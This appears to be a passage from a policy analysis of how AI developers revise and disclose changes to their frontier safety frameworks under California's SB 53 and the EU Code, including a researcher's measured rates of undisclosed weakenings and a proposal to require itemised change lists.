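| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 2018–2024 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.3 | Pace expected without AI | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Pace expected without AI, and fastest earlier pace | 2.1 and 1.5 | No |

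With the number in place, DeepMind would have found it hard to deny that the model had crossed the threshold. The "e.g." gave DeepMind some room to argue, but it would have had to explain why a speed-up larger than its own example didn't count. Version 3.0 has no number, so DeepMind could compare the result with the average and say that the model had crossed the threshold, or compare it with the fastest period and say that it hadn't, because an increase of 50% isn't substantial.

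Anthropic's version 3.4 also lets the model through, but for a different reason. It keeps a numerical threshold, and under these assumptions a model would not cross it until progress reached 2.8 times the average pace. Because the threshold is a number, anyone with the same data would reach the same answer, and a critic could argue that it is too high.

A numerical threshold can be imprecise. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to reliably tell 1.9 from 2.1, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose a method that gives a lower figure. A number still helps because people then argue less about the meaning of "substantially" and more about the measurement, which other researchers can check.

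### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Other developers have also removed numbers, and Zhu found that frameworks repeatedly dropped them from the definitions of their triggers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had planned to assess its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this plan with separate criteria for a model's context, use and impact. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic dropped its rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute requires a full assessment.

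The number that xAI removed had a more direct effect because it was a condition for releasing a model. In its December 2025 framework, xAI required a dishonesty rate below one in two for deployment on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. The company also planned to add limits tied to other tests. In its June 2026 framework, xAI instead says it will apply acceptance criteria, with a margin of security, to decide whether each risk it identifies is acceptable, but it gives no number in that passage.

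The old limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of every 100 test cases would have passed. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, so such a model would not necessarily lie to half its users, but that is still a lot of lying for a model that a company considers safe to release. The test also measures only honesty, and an honest model could still help someone attack a power grid.

The new wording is broader because it covers every risk that xAI identifies, and its language is close to that of the EU Code, whose safety chapter xAI has signed. But it is weaker because outsiders can no longer check whether xAI complies. Anyone able to run MASK on a released model could have tested whether xAI had broken the old rule. To judge compliance with the new one, they would have to know xAI's criteria and trust that xAI applied them. xAI could have kept the numerical threshold, or tightened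 it to one in ten, and added the broader rule as well.

### OpenAI's Critical level

When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, it was already rewriting the document that defines that level.

OpenAI had already changed its requirements for Critical models in 2025. Under the beta, a second test, run with safeguards on, decided whether OpenAI could keep developing a Critical model or release it. Version 2 drops that rule and instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. Like the beta, it restricts development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

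The two rules differ in who can tell whether OpenAI has followed them. OpenAI could publish a second test score, and others might dispute it. Under version 2, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff describe the protections in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. Executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The standard for High models also relies on safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. AI Lab Watch called this standard "super vague" and said it was impossible to judge the level of security from the principles OpenAI listed.

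Passing the beta's second test could also have been misleading, because it would have shown only that OpenAI's own testers had failed to get past the protections. An argument that considers all the evidence might be better, but version 2 does not specify how strong that argument has to be.

In September, OpenAI followed version 2 in at least one respect. It applied the Critical label under the existing text and said that the model needed stronger safeguards, when it could have waited for a new definition. Version 2 leaves OpenAI to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders can't settle the question by comparing the company's actions with the text.

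By early October 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published the rewritten framework. OpenAI has good reason to rewrite it, since a clearer standard for Critical models would answer the criticism that version 2 is vague. But the new version could also raise the Critical threshold so that Astra was only High. OpenAI would then no longer have to protect the model to the Critical standard during development, even though the model would be no less capable.

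OpenAI classified Astra as Critical before changing the definition, so when the new text appears, readers can check whether the model still meets it. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 standard and then announced that it had met it, so there is no earlier claim to compare with the new one.

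## Moving commitments between documents and editing without notice

California law may not require OpenAI to justify the changes when it publishes its rewritten Preparedness Framework, because the company has named a different document as its legal framework. Anthropic has done the same. Each company now has a document written to satisfy regulators and an older policy that sets out its own approach to severe risks.

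California requires a developer to follow its framework and to justify any material change to it. If only the compliance document counts as the framework, the developer could weaken a promise in its older policy without giving a reason. It could also move a promise between the two documents, which might change whether anyone can enforce it even if the wording stays the same.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

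Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the new document would serve as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy". It repeated this on its website in July 2026.

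Anthropic also wrote in December that the law would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models became more capable or competition intensified. It was referring to transparency practices, such as publishing a framework, which the law does make compulsory. But Anthropic's promise to pause was in the policy it had just described as voluntary, and it dropped the promise less than ten weeks later. It did so openly, but if Anthropic is right about which document the law covers, California did not require it to explain the change.

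The two documents cover different risks. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research under the voluntary policy. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks without explanation, although cyber had only ever been under "active assessment" there. Anthropic hadn't abandoned these risks, because the compliance framework had covered all three since December.

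Anthropic's promise about security audits is the clearest example of a commitment that moved between documents. In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic expected audits to include independent checks of its threat modelling, tests of a sample of its security controls, and regular attempts by renowned experts to break in. Version 3.0 has nothing equivalent. Zhu found the closest match in the compliance framework, where Anthropic promises regular tests and independent reviews of its security controls but says much less about what they must include. Anthropic did not mention the move in its explanation of version 3.0.

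The new promise is vaguer but may be easier to enforce, since the law requires Anthropic to follow its compliance framework. Zhu had only the July 2026 text of that framework to compare, so the promise may not have been in it when version 3.0 came out in February.

Anthropic's changelog for the compliance framework shows that it often changed soon after the voluntary policy:

| Compliance framework | What Anthropic listed | Related version of the voluntary policy |
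|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 19 December 2025 | Initial version | |
| Version 1.1, 2 March 2026 | New risk tiers in all four categories, including the first for manipulation | 3.0, 6 days earlier |
| Version 1.2, 8 June 2026 | New thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons; changes in terminology | 3.1, 67 days earlier, and 3.3, 13 days earlier |
| Version 2, 24 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research; corrections to terminology | 3.4, 16 days earlier |

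Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three of the document's four versions from the portal where it publishes them, leaving only version 2. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it. This matters most for version 1.1, in which Anthropic revised every category "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the earlier texts, nobody outside the company can tell whether it made the thresholds easier or harder to cross.

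Anthropic's public record of its voluntary policy is better than its record of the document it treats as legally binding. The company keeps every version of the voluntary policy since 2023 on its website and publishes redlines for most of the recent changes.

In its July changelog entry, Anthropic said it changed the automated research threshold in its compliance framework to match version 3.4 of its voluntary policy. Version 3.4 does contain a real explanation. But if citing the voluntary policy is enough to satisfy the law, a company could change that policy for any reason and then cite the change to justify changing its compliance framework.

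The two documents can also conflict. Anthropic redefined its automated research threshold in the voluntary policy on 2 April but did not revise the one in the compliance framework until 8 June. For nearly ten weeks, a model could apparently have crossed the threshold in one document but not in the other.

### OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) on 28 May 2026. In the introduction, OpenAI states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California law. It also says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements".

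As examples of how the documents differ, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' thresholds for computing power. A model that used too little computing power to be covered by either law could therefore still fall under the framework.

The newer document sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its top tier for cyberattacks is much the same as the Critical level that Astra reached. If OpenAI raised the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework so that Astra was only High, Astra would still belong in the top tier of the legal document unless OpenAI changed that too, and it would probably have to publish a justification for that change.

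But the top tier would protect the public less than the Critical level does. OpenAI promises measures tailored to the model "as appropriate", rather than particular safeguards for each tier. It also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It says only that it may approve further development when the risk is acceptable, which is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development.

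The legal document is stricter in one way, since unlike the Preparedness Framework, it has no provision for lowering safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model.

Both companies promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update to their compliance documents. California law requires only the justification, but it also requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the Attorney General could arguably penalise either company for publishing a justification without a changelog. Neither company promises to list every change.

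California's law took effect on 1 January, almost five months before OpenAI published the new document. Unless OpenAI had designated another document in the meantime, its legal framework during those months was most likely the Preparedness Framework. If so, OpenAI replaced its legal framework in May, which seems to be a material modification. In the announcement, OpenAI explained what the new document was for and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but it did not justify the differences between them.

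### Which document California can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said clearly which document they consider their legal framework, but a court might not agree. California's legislature defined a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the companies' older policies seem to fit that definition too.

| Event | If only the designated document counts | If any document that fits the definition counts |
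|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause, 24 February 2026 | No justification required | Justification due by 26 March (Anthropic published its reasons with the new version) |
| OpenAI replaces the Preparedness Framework | No justification required, unless the legal document changes too | Justification due within 30 days |
| Anthropic fails to publish a Risk Report that only its voluntary policy requires | No breach of its framework | Penalty of up to $1 million |

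The companies have a good argument for the narrower reading. A developer needs to know which of its statements can lead to a fine, and naming one document makes that clear. If every safety policy were enforceable, companies might delete any promise that went further than the law required, which the legislature presumably didn't want.

On the other hand, the narrower reading would let a company put its strictest promises where the Attorney General can't enforce them and still get public credit for them. Anthropic could point out that its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. But a policy for preventing disasters on that scale would also cover many incidents that meet one of the statute's tests, more than 50 deaths. Anthropic also concedes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

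OpenAI's documents are harder to separate. OpenAI says that its legal framework and its Preparedness Framework "together describe" its practices, and the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment. A court might decide that this appendix is part of the legal framework even if the rest of the Preparedness Framework is not.

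No court or regulator appears to have ruled on this. Under either reading, a company can't make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it was following its voluntary policy, it might break the law even if that policy is not its legal framework.

Companies can comply with both the California law and the EU Code using one document. METR's sample framework, drafted from both, marks which passages come from each and which come from neither. A developer could do the same and state which of the extra promises it considers binding.

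### Microsoft's review interval

A company that keeps all its promises in one document has a reason to cut them back to what the law requires, since each extra promise adds legal risk. Microsoft may have done this in February 2026, when it revised its Frontier Governance Framework (not to be confused with OpenAI's). In the first version, Microsoft promised to discuss how the framework might need to improve "every six months", which it changed to "at least every twelve months".

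Microsoft's changelog describes the edit as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Readers could not tell from this that the interval had doubled from six months to a year. The explanation is also incomplete, because California and the EU require reviews at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept holding a discussion every six months.

The change may not matter much in practice. The EU Code, which Microsoft has signed, requires a review more thorough than a discussion, and one careful assessment a year could be more useful than two meetings. But Microsoft could have added that review and kept the meetings. Several important models can come out within six months, so the extra meeting might have helped Microsoft catch a problem earlier.

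In the rest of the revision, Zhu counted nine commitments that Microsoft weakened, removed or relocated, four that it strengthened and eight that it added. The six items in Microsoft's changelog fully identify only three of these 21 changes.

### Edits without a new version number

A changelog doesn't help readers who don't know there is a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced its framework file without changing the version label. Most of the edits were harmless. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed text that had not displayed properly.

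Meta published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025. By 28 March, a different file had the same version number. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models covered, so the framework no longer applied to models that only equalled the best in the world.

Suppose a competitor offered a highly capable model only through its own website, where it could block dangerous requests. If Meta then built an equally capable model and published the weights, anyone could download it and train away its protections. The revised framework would not have covered Meta's model, even though releasing it would create a new danger.

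Meta also changed the wording that determined when it would withhold a model, replacing "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario". Zhu classed this change as material too.

Two developers quoting "version 1.1" of Meta's framework to each other in April 2025 could have been reading different rules. Meta could have avoided this by recording its change, as Google DeepMind did in March 2025 when it corrected a link in its framework and added a page noting the correction.

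Meta made its edit before the California law took effect. If it made the same edit now, it would probably have to publish a justification, because the edit changes which models the framework covers. The EU Code would require a new version number and a changelog, but Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

### xAI's missing explanations

xAI has revised its framework four times and, as far as Zhu could find, has never published an explanation. Three of those revisions came before California's duty took effect. The fourth is dated 30 June 2026, and Zhu found 44 material changes in it, including the removal of the limit on dishonesty. If the law applied to xAI and any of these changes was material in the legal sense, xAI had until 30 July to publish a justification.

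The law probably applies. xAI uses the statute's term for a framework in its document's title, which suggests that it considers itself covered. xAI would also have difficulty arguing that none of the 44 changes was material.

xAI may have published a justification that Zhu missed, such as a short statement on a legal page or one behind a login. He looked for changelogs, version tables, redlines and announcement posts, and checked both the developers' websites and the Internet Archive. But the statute requires developers to publish the justification "clearly and conspicuously", and one that a researcher couldn't find while looking for it would probably not meet that standard.

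A changelog sent only to the EU's AI Office would not satisfy California's duty to inform the public. The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that xAI missed a deadline. The Attorney General could settle this by asking xAI where it published its justification, but no public record of such a request has turned up.

### What outside monitors can detect

California relies heavily on outsiders to notice such gaps. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

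The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. This kind of tracking suits a case like Meta's, because comparing a saved copy with the current one shows every changed word, regardless of the version number.

It is less useful for judging what a change means. Deleting "match or" looks trivial in a list of edits, and a reader has to know what the sentence does to see that the deletion excludes a whole class of models. The Midas Project also does not measure how much of the change companies disclose, as Zhu points out, or test whether they are less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them.

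Comparing two versions of one document also can't show that a promise has moved to another, so someone has to read both documents together. A monitor tracking only Anthropic's voluntary policy would have recorded the audit promise as deleted, while one tracking only the compliance framework might have recorded it as new. Monitoring public pages can't reveal what is in the unredacted frameworks that companies give to the AI Office, or whether a company is following its published one.

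Saved copies are essential because companies can take documents down. Zhu has published a digital fingerprint of each file he collected, so anyone can download a framework and check whether the developer has altered it since. He couldn't obtain the first three versions of Anthropic's compliance framework, so he has no fingerprints for them. If someone saved a copy of version 1 or 1.1 before Anthropic withdrew it, a comparison would show which way the thresholds moved in March.

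## How much changes, and how much developers disclose

Zhu had copies of nearly every version of the frameworks, so he could trace each promise from one version to the next. He recorded what happened to each promise and checked whether the developer had told its readers. His "silent revision rate" is the share of important changes that the developer's own account fails to identify. Nobody else seems to have measured this across companies, so what we know about it depends heavily on his method.

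### How the count works

Zhu's collection contains nineteen revisions that came with a new version number or date, and he traced twelve of them. He left out five because Anthropic had published a redline of each, showing every change. He also left out two from early 2025, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind.

For each of the twelve, he listed every commitment in the older text, looked for its counterpart in the newer one, and then searched the newer text for commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 entries, with some promises counted more than once. For example, a promise that xAI carried through all four of its revisions appears four times.

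He labeled each entry retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or relocated. "Relocated" meant that the promise had moved to a companion document or a list of recommendations. He counted a change as material if it altered what the promise covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly the developer states it, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording a promise at the same strength didn't count.

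Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the promise, so deleting an item from it is a material change, while a list that begins with "such as" is only an illustration. A commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counts as weakened. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 54 were mixed in this way. Counting them could inflate the number of weakenings, but leaving them out lowers the weakened share only from 75% to 70%.

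He then compared each material change with the developer's revision account. He classed a change as announced if someone who read only the account would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. He classed it as partly announced if the account named the commitment, or a specific group of commitments that included it, without saying how it had changed. For example, Microsoft described making a review half as frequent as "adjusting the update cadence". He classed a change as silent if the account named neither the commitment nor a specific group that included it. General phrases such as "refined processes" didn't count.

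### One revision worked through

The middle category is large, so Zhu reports two rates:

- Strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27.

- Strict rate = (31 + 27) ÷ 86 = 0.67
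- Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31

So for two in three changes, a reader relying on Anthropic's explanation would not have learned what happened to that particular promise, and for nearly one in three changes they would not even have known where to look.

The 86 changes include 26 new commitments, which Anthropic disclosed more fully than the ones it cut back or moved. By Zhu's figures, it did not fully announce 12 of the 26 new commitments, compared with 43 of the 56 that it weakened, removed or relocated.

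These rates count every change equally. Dropping the promise to pause was by far the most important edit in version 3.0, and Anthropic explained it at length, so it counts as one announced change. A company that hid its most important change but listed dozens of trivial ones would score better than Anthropic did. The rates are a fair measure of how complete an account is, but readers still have to look at the individual changes to see whether a company hid anything serious.

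### What developers announce

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which together contain 392 material changes. The strict rate across them is 64% (95% interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate is 30% (26% to 35%). Anthropic's two revisions contain 165 of these changes, so the totals depend heavily on one company.

The other four revisions are xAI's. The company published no accounts of them, so Zhu gives it no rate and leaves its 88 material changes out of the totals. Counting all of them as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Leaving them out is defensible, because the rates measure how good companies' accounts are and xAI has none. But it makes a company with a poor changelog look worse in the ranking than a company with no changelog.

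Across the twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them (230 of 306, with an interval of 70% to 80%). Dropping any one company leaves the share between 67% and 78%, so no single developer produces the result. This excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as an improvement, the share would fall to just under half. Counting them all that way would be too generous, since many are vague, but the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole have shrunk.

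The next table breaks down the 392 changes by direction and by how well the developer announced them.

| Direction of the change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened (54) | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |
| Added (151) | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) |
| All (392) | 140 (36%) | 134 (34%) | 118 (30%) |

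On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu's formula gives an interval of 63% to 76% for weakenings and 39% to 65% for strengthenings. The second interval is wide because there were only 54 strengthenings. Zhu estimates that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

That probability is likely too low. His test treats each change as independent, but one team usually writes all the changes in a revision and one account covers them all. He criticizes a similar test for this elsewhere in the paper. Still, the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, though it is only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, too few to compare. The gap remains without Anthropic's two revisions, when the figures are 79% and 48%.

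The asymmetry nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers tended to say so when they strengthened a promise, but were more likely to write only that something in that area had changed when they weakened one.

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. The first is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. It means that information gets lost because of how an organisation divides its work, without anyone deciding to hide it. People who write a changelog remember the revision by its themes and may not think about each sentence that changed. This would explain why so many accounts are vague, but not why they are vaguer about bad news. The second is that organisations like to show outsiders the procedures they have added and talk less about the ones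 they have relaxed. This fits the pattern better, but Zhu does not infer intent, because the employees who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

### Long explanations and short lists

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but did not fully identify 67% of the changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long, in six items, and did not fully identify 48%, the lowest strict rate of the eight. One reason is that DeepMind made only 27 material changes.

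Zhu argues that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its length. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to leave out less. The rank correlation between the strict rate and the number of items is −0.58, compared with −0.24 for the number of words. This is weak evidence, since with eight cases a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to pass the usual test of significance. The correlation also weakens to −0.13 if one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

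Accounts written as continuous prose left out 70% of changes, and itemised ones left out 61%. He checked every way of dividing the eight revisions into groups of the same sizes, and 13% produced a gap at least that large, so he treats the difference as unproven.

Developers look better when disclosure is counted by section instead of by commitment. They disclosed the direction of at least one change in about half of the 170 sections that changed. That might be enough for a casual reader, but not for an auditor who has to check a particular commitment.

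### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who labelled the commitments, and Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, helped him produce the first set of labels. He then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one and accepted the other 466 after finding one error in a sample of 45.

To test the labels, he had the same model repeat the work three times and re-examined the 249 rows where any of the repeats disagreed with him. He also gave fifty entries to two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They agreed with him almost perfectly on whether a change was material, nearly as well on its direction, and much less on whether the developer had announced it. On that last question they scored 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Klaus Krippendorff, who invented the method, considers 0.667 the minimum for even tentative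 conclusions.

Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. This casts doubt on the gap between weakenings and strengthenings, because the gap exists only on the strict reading, which depends on that distinction. The gap was larger, at 75% against 50%, before he re-examined the disputed rows, and it remained afterward. But he also wrote the rules and had the final say on those rows.

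The lenient rate has a different problem. The two models mostly agreed with him about which changes were wholly silent, but his own earlier labels put the rate at 53%, not 30%. It fell mainly because he moved 80 rows from silent to partly announced when he re-examined them. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Someone who required slightly more specific hints could reasonably get a lenient rate well above 30%.

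All the models that did the labelling come from Anthropic, one of the companies being assessed. Their labels show no obvious favouritism. Anthropic's strict rate is 62%, close to the average, and 88% of its changes to existing commitments count as weakenings, a higher share than for any other company except OpenAI. But there are no human labels to compare these figures with, and models from one company may share blind spots, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right. Zhu has published the fifty entries with their instructions, so a few volunteers could label them for comparison in a few days.

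He also has no comparison data from other industries. Banks and airlines may also leave out two-thirds of the changes when they describe revisions to their public policies. The rate shows that readers can't rely on AI developers' accounts of their changes, but it doesn't show that these developers are unusually secretive.

### Before and after 1 January 2026

Zhu compared revisions published before and after California's law took effect. The strict rate of undisclosed changes rose from 60% (92 of 153) to 67% (160 of 239), so developers disclosed slightly less under the law. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell from 78% to 72%.

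Both differences depend on which companies happened to revise their frameworks in each period. His table has enough detail to separate them:

| Developer | Weakenings before 2026 | Weakenings since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47 of 57 (82%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| OpenAI | 30 of 32 (94%) | No revision |
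| Meta | No traced revision | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Microsoft | No revision | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Naver | No revision | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| All | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| All except Anthropic | 66 of 87 (76%) | 61 of 102 (60%) |

Without Anthropic, the weakening share falls much further, from 76% to 60%, which looks encouraging for the law. The strict disclosure rate hardly changes without Anthropic, at 65% before and 67% after, so Anthropic accounts for most of the apparent decline in disclosure.

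But the improvement also depends on which companies are counted. OpenAI weakened almost every commitment it changed in 2025 and has not revised its Preparedness Framework since, so it raises the earlier figure and has no effect on the later one. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the figures are 65% before and 60% after, hardly a difference. Only three companies made traced revisions in both periods. Anthropic and xAI weakened a larger share of their commitments in the later period, and DeepMind weakened a smaller share.

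A result that changes this much when one company drops out can't show what the law did. There are only three explained revisions before the date and five after it. There was also no group of similar developers outside the law to compare against. Naver comes closest, because it may not have used enough computing power for California's law to cover it. Removing it from the later group barely changes either figure. Models also came closer to the companies' thresholds during these years, which gave developers more reason to loosen promises whatever the law required.

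The strict rate is also a poor test of whether companies complied, since California doesn't require them to list the changes in their justifications. Every company could follow the law without changing the strict rate.

Developers added 121 commitments in the traced revisions since January 2026, compared with 52 in the earlier ones, though 57 of the 121 are Meta's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) report card that five leading developers published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

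### Scoring the frameworks instead of counting changes

Another way to measure a revision is to grade the whole framework before and after. Stelling and colleagues were scoring frameworks against 65 criteria when xAI and Google DeepMind issued new versions, and the researchers re-scored both. xAI's August 2025 framework replaced a February draft, and Google DeepMind's new framework was version 3.0.

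xAI lost points on outside checks of its safeguards, outside replication of its tests, external audits, emergency procedures and sharing information with others, mostly because it had replaced "would" with "may". DeepMind lost points on defining its thresholds and its tolerance for risk, on monitoring whether its protections still work, and on internal bodies that can challenge management. xAI's new version scored 16% and DeepMind's scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues list the criteria on which scores fell but give no totals for the old versions, so it's hard to say how much the revisions lowered the scores overall.

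Zhu also found more weakenings than strengthenings in both revisions. The two studies are not fully independent, because he used examples from the other paper to calibrate his coding rules. The other paper's scores show how good a framework is after a revision, but they can miss changes outside the 65 criteria. Zhu's count includes those changes but gives serious and minor ones equal weight. It also includes the 17 commitments that the two companies strengthened, whereas the scoring paper's tables list only changes that lowered a score.

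The scoring paper warns that a lower score may not mean worse practice, and that outsiders can't tell unless the developer publishes a changelog or its reasons. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an example of better practice because the company gave extensive public reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The strict rate of 67% for the same revision is consistent with this, since a company can explain its main decision well without identifying most of its other edits.

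### A duty to list every change

Zhu concludes that the laws require the wrong thing, because a developer can comply without saying which promises changed. He proposes that developers should also have to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. For example, Microsoft's entry for its review could read "Discussion of improvements to this framework: every six months before, at least every twelve months now. Weaker." This entry would take no longer to write than the vague line Microsoft published.

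He tested the idea on version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, a small revision that came with a redline, a changelog inside the document and an entry on Anthropic's website. He found five material changes, all of which appear in the redline. In the changelog and the website entry, Anthropic fully described only three. It said that it had changed how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but not in which direction. It didn't mention that it had changed the comparison that decides when a Risk Report must cover an internal model.

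Requiring a redline makes sense because software can produce one in seconds and it is hard to leave anything out by accident. But a redline does not always satisfy the duty Zhu proposes, which would require developers to state the direction of each change. Zhu writes that a redline does this "mechanically", yet in his own test, neither the redline nor any other text from Anthropic stated the direction of two of the five changes. Readers would have had to work out the effect of those changes from the altered words.

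The test was also easy, because Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 has only 15 marked passages, six of them minor edits such as the new version number and date. Version 3.0 was a restructured document with 86 material changes, and a redline of it would have been mostly deleted and inserted paragraphs. For a rewrite like that, the list would be more useful than the redline but take more work.

Labeling each change seems manageable, since the people who make 86 changes presumably know what they are. Companies would probably object more to the legal risk, because a plaintiff or a journalist could quote the word "weaker" next to a safety promise. A company might also avoid a sensible correction because it would have to label it "weaker." Allowing a sentence of explanation beside each entry would help.

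The developer would still decide which changes were material, as it does now under California's law. The six kinds of change that Zhu uses could serve as a definition, and his tests suggest that different readers, at least if they are language models, would apply them in much the same way. A legislator would also have to deal with changes that make a promise stricter in one respect and looser in another. A company would be tempted to list only the stricter part, so each entry should give both. Developers did not fully announce six of the eight commitments they moved, so the entry for a moved promise should name the document it moved to.

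Omissions are easier to catch in a list of changes than in a vague paragraph. If a developer writes "we refined our procedures", nobody can show that the statement is false, but if it lists twelve changes and a researcher finds a thirteenth, anyone can see the omission. In California, the Attorney General could then ask whether the list was materially misleading. The EU's AI Office, which already receives every version, could draw up such lists itself.

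## Whether the duty deters weakening or only records it

If a duty to explain changes deters weakening, we would expect developers to weaken their frameworks less often, by less, or later than they would without it. If it only records weakening, we would expect the same changes with better explanations.

Developers might also write vaguer promises from the start, because California can now fine them for breaking firm ones. A company that writes "we may delay release" in 2026 has almost nothing left to weaken in 2027, so counting weakenings alone would make it look as if the law had deterred weakening. Researchers would also need to check how firm the new promises are.

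Deterrence is hard to observe because it happens inside companies. If a lawyer talks an executive out of an edit, nobody outside learns that the edit was proposed. It is easier to work out what consequences a developer would face for weakening its framework if it follows the rules and explains the change properly.

### What an explained weakening costs

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, or $1 million about every 8 minutes. Even if a court treated each of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a separate violation, the maximum fine would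 be $86 million, or about 11 hours of third-quarter revenue.

The fine does not punish weakening itself, so a developer that loosens a promise and explains the change on time would owe nothing even if the maximum were $1 billion. The current maximum is probably enough to get developers to write an explanation, since that takes a few days of staff time.

The EU's maximum fine is much higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for just the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The Commission can count a weakened framework against a company, so even a well-explained change carries some risk.

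**Liability for false statements.** An honest explanation of a weakened framework doesn't break SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and a looser promise is harder to misrepresent later. But plaintiffs can use a company's candid statements against it in court. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening pages of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consist largely of the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

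A company lawyer who read that complaint might well advise against giving a long, frank account of why a safety promise had become unworkable. This kind of liability therefore discourages frank explanations more than weakening itself, and a company's safest response is a short, bland justification.

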